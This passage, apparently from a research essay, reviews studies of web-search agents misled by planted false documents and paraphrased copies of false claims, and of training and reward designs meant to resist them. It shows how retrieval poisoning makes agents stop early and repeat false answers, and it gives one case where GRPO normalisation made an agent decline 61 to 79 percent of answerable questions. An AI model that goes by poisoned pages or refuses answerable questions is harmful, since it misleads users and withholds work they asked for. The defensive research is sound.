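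But when GPT-4o-mini received the original unsourced Wikipedia text instead, it still accepted seven. It apparently treated the origin of the claim as one more source that agreed. Ten hand-picked cases are too few to estimate rates reliably, and the models may have known some of the hoaxes already. Still, the result suggests the pipeline may have to state where a claim began, because a weak model won't always infer it from the pages.

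Removing near-identical pages is not enough, because sites reword what they copy. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B then switched to the false answer on 59 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With near-duplicates removed from the search results, it switched on 63 percent. A defence called TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and filters out suspicious groups, lowered the switching rate to 23 percent for eight copies but only to 42 percent for three.

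Checking that sources agree works best combined with auditing. After the auditor removes the unconfirmed transfers, the developer can look for a second source for the precise reports that remain, since these more often concern events that several reporters saw. At $5 per 1,000 searches, two searches per question would cost a cent. The developer would mainly lose true stories that only one outlet has covered, such as news from minor leagues.

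### Misleading pages during the search

Audits, question checks and comparisons of sources make the reference answers more reliable, but they don't change the pages that the agent finds when it searches. An agent trained entirely on sound questions will still come across rumours and invented match reports. Someone could reasonably argue that developers should focus on making agents harder to mislead.

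*DRNoise* (2026) measures the size of this problem with 100 research tasks, each with one correct answer that an agent can work out from records such as delivery logs and audits. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, but two separate chains of records lead to the same company. Each task also has a second version, in which the researchers add one ordinary-looking document that directly gives a wrong answer. For the supplier task, this document is a short review in a trade publication.

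| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, initially solved too few tasks for a useful comparison. The four models in the table gave exactly the answer in the false document on 73 to 98 percent of the tasks they had solved before.

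The agents usually had some true evidence too. In a detailed run with GPT-5.4, every attempt retrieved both the false document and at least one true record. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of attempts that found a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16 percent. The agent sometimes gave the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it.

A simple model in *DRNoise* explains why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose an agent has read the false claim and needs $m$ more searches to refute it. If it stops with probability $s$ before each search, it gives the false answer with probability

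$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With three searches to go and a 20 percent chance of stopping before each, the agent has a 49 percent chance of stopping before it finishes. It would always answer correctly if it finished, and a larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before the budget runs out.

The tasks are harder than most questions about sport, because no page gives the correct answer directly. The true score of a football match usually appears on many pages, so an agent should do better on those questions. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks with the false document present, up from 12. But 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document still ended in the false answer.

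Instructions help somewhat. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Two versions of a more specific instruction, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. These instructions were written with knowledge of the trick, so the results overstate how well a developer's instructions would work against unfamiliar kinds of misleading pages.

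Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested a situation closer to ordinary web search. They generated thousands of linked articles on invented websites, so they knew which claims were true. They placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results and left all the true articles in place. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and OpenAI o3's fell from 48.4 to 16.7 percent. GPT-5 hardly searched more, averaging 6.6 tool calls instead of 6.5, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People who answered a sample of the questions scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it, so the questions were still answerable when it was present.

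Newer models may resist such pages better. But even a perfect fact-checker wouldn't solve the whole problem, because true pages can mislead too. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had received. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. MindWatcher made a similar mistake when it read a page about John Jay and answered the question about Mount Rushmore with his name.

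### Training agents to cope

Ordinary training on correct answers doesn't reliably teach an agent to resist copied false claims. Yang, Zeng and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with correct answers and an unaltered collection of documents, rewarding only exact matches. After training, a single copy of a false claim misled the agent on 35 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, down from 42 percent, but eight copies misled it on 68 percent, up from 59 percent.

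The copies fill the top of the search results, and the agent stops before it finds the original evidence. This reward doesn't discourage stopping at the first page that offers an answer, because in an unaltered collection that answer is usually right. The reward is also the same for a wrong answer as for an admission that the evidence is missing. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the agent declined to answer 47 percent of the questions before training and between 3 and 14 percent after it, across three training runs.

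Their remedy, EchoSpec, trains the agent on altered versions of the collection. Some versions contain copies that repeat a false claim, and others contain copies with the same wording that repeat the true one, so the agent can't tell which claim is true from the style or number of copies. The researchers also rewrite the original evidence to support a different answer, or delete it so that the agent should decline to answer.

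Before reinforcement learning, the agent learns from examples in which a larger model, guided by hints, searches past the copies. The examples matter because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent already shows sometimes. Without them, eight copies still misled the agent on 69 percent of the questions.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer if the agent has also found the original evidence, and 0.25 if it has not. Declining to answer earns 1 if the evidence is missing and 0 if the question has an answer. A wrong answer costs a penalty $\lambda$, set at 0.1. If the agent has found the evidence and has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth more on average than declining when

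$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the threshold is 9 percent.

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the penalty $\lambda$ when the group has no correct answers. If two of eight rollouts decline and six answer wrongly, those that decline get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. In the researchers' tests, this soon made the agent decline 61 to 79 percent of the questions that had an answer. They therefore leave out the division, as Chang and colleagues do for their search agent. With a penalty of 0.1, the advantages in this group are then +0.075 and −0.025.

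After this training, eight false copies misled the agent on 29 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. With eight false copies present, it found the original evidence on 26 percent of all questions, up from 7 percent for the untrained model, and answered 17 percent correctly, up from 5.5 percent. The agent also declined to answer 38 percent of the questions without evidence and 28 percent of those with it, so it was poor at telling the two apart.

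In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with unclear users and faulty tools. A language model made some of the tools' results incomplete, cluttered or false, or replaced them with errors. In airline tasks with such disturbances, Qwen3-32B's success rate was 46.0 percent after this training and 39.0 percent after the same kind of training without disturbances. When tested without disturbances, it also did better after this training, with a success rate of 49.5 percent compared with 46.5 percent.

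The amount of noise mattered. The researchers disturbed at most half of the rollouts for each task and made the disturbances harder as the agent improved. On food-delivery tasks with disturbances, a smaller model trained this way succeeded 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent after training without noise and 13.3 percent after training with every rollout disturbed.

They also calculated advantages separately for the disturbed and undisturbed rollouts. Suppose all four undisturbed rollouts succeed and all four disturbed ones fail. In a single group, the successful rollouts would get +1 and the others −1, even if the agent had behaved equally well in both. With separate groups, all the advantages are zero, so the agent isn't penalized for the disturbances. These findings are encouraging, but false tool results were only one of several disturbances, and customer service differs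 from web research.

Another approach teaches agents to choose where they search. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes WebFilter, a method that rewards the agent for using search commands that limit results to certain websites or dates. The share of queries with such commands rose from under 10 to over 75 percent. Adding these rewards to training raised accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, from 49.4 to 55.1 percent on HotpotQA and from 64.9 to 73.1 percent on Bamboogle, both sets of multi-step questions. Accuracy fell slightly on a third set, Natural Questions.

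The researchers used ordinary question sets without planted false pages, so the gains may come from more precise searches rather than better resistance to misinformation. Choosing sources also helps only if the chosen sources are reliable. WebFilter's instructions favour Wikipedia, where the false claims in *LaunderBench*'s ten cases began, and an agent that trusted *She Kicks* for its history would have found the invented cup final report there.

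A developer can avoid the live web during training. *SearchGym* (2026) describes a simulated web built from a checked collection of facts, with documents written to match them. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained there scored 10.6 percent higher, in relative terms, than the ASearcher agent across nine test sets. Because the documents match the facts, the reference answers should be sound without an audit. But an agent that trains only on consistent documents gets no practice with false ones unless the developer adds them, as Shah and Ozgur did for their test.

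### Why this training needs correct reference answers

An agent can learn to reject a false page only if the reward favours the true answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues leave each task's goal unchanged when they disturb the conversation so that the rewards don't become misleading. EchoSpec depends even more on the stored answer, because the researchers write the false pages to contradict it. If the stored answer were wrongly "Port Lennox", the supposedly false pages might correctly report that Reval plays for Harwick Town, and training would teach the agent to keep searching after finding the true answer.

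WebFilter's reward has the same weakness. A rollout in the correct format gets up to 0.4 from a judge's verdict on the answer, up to 0.4 for the answer's word overlap with the reference answer, and up to 0.2 for useful search commands. If all three are zero, it still gets 0.1 for using a search command. Suppose the reference answer is "Port Lennox", and an agent restricts its search to Harwick Town's official site, finds Reval in the squad list and answers "Harwick Town". It gets 0.1 if the judge gives no credit for the commands. An agent that reads a gossip page and repeats the rumour gets 0.8 without using any search commands.

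More detailed rewards can carry the error into individual steps. Besides checking questions, *TRACE* introduces a training method that rewards each tool call for making the reference answer easier to predict. A fixed copy of the model estimates how probable the reference answer is after each call. If $d_k$ is the remaining gap after call $k$, based on the negative logarithm of that probability, the next call earns

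$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns 0.69, and one that widens it by half earns −0.41. This helps on sound questions, because a good search earns credit even if the final answer is wrong. Rewarding calls this way raised Qwen3-4B's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches, from 30.0 percent with GRPO to 35.6 percent. But if the reference answer is "Port Lennox", opening a gossip page would probably earn credit and opening the squad list would lose it. The algorithms that correct for noisy rewards would not help here either.

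Auditing and training against misleading pages therefore address different parts of the problem, and a developer can combine them. The articles the auditor discards could serve as the misleading pages. For example, once the transfer window has closed and an official squad list shows that Reval stayed, the developer could write a question from the list and add the old rumour to the search results in some rollouts. An agent would then earn the reward for checking the squad list but not for repeating the rumour. REDSearcher's offline search already includes distracting material for a similar purpose.

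The false 3–1 report would still get through such a combined pipeline. An agent that found the correct score on the live web would then lose the reward, even if its training had prepared it well for misleading pages. The developer would have to check the score against official results or a second outlet.
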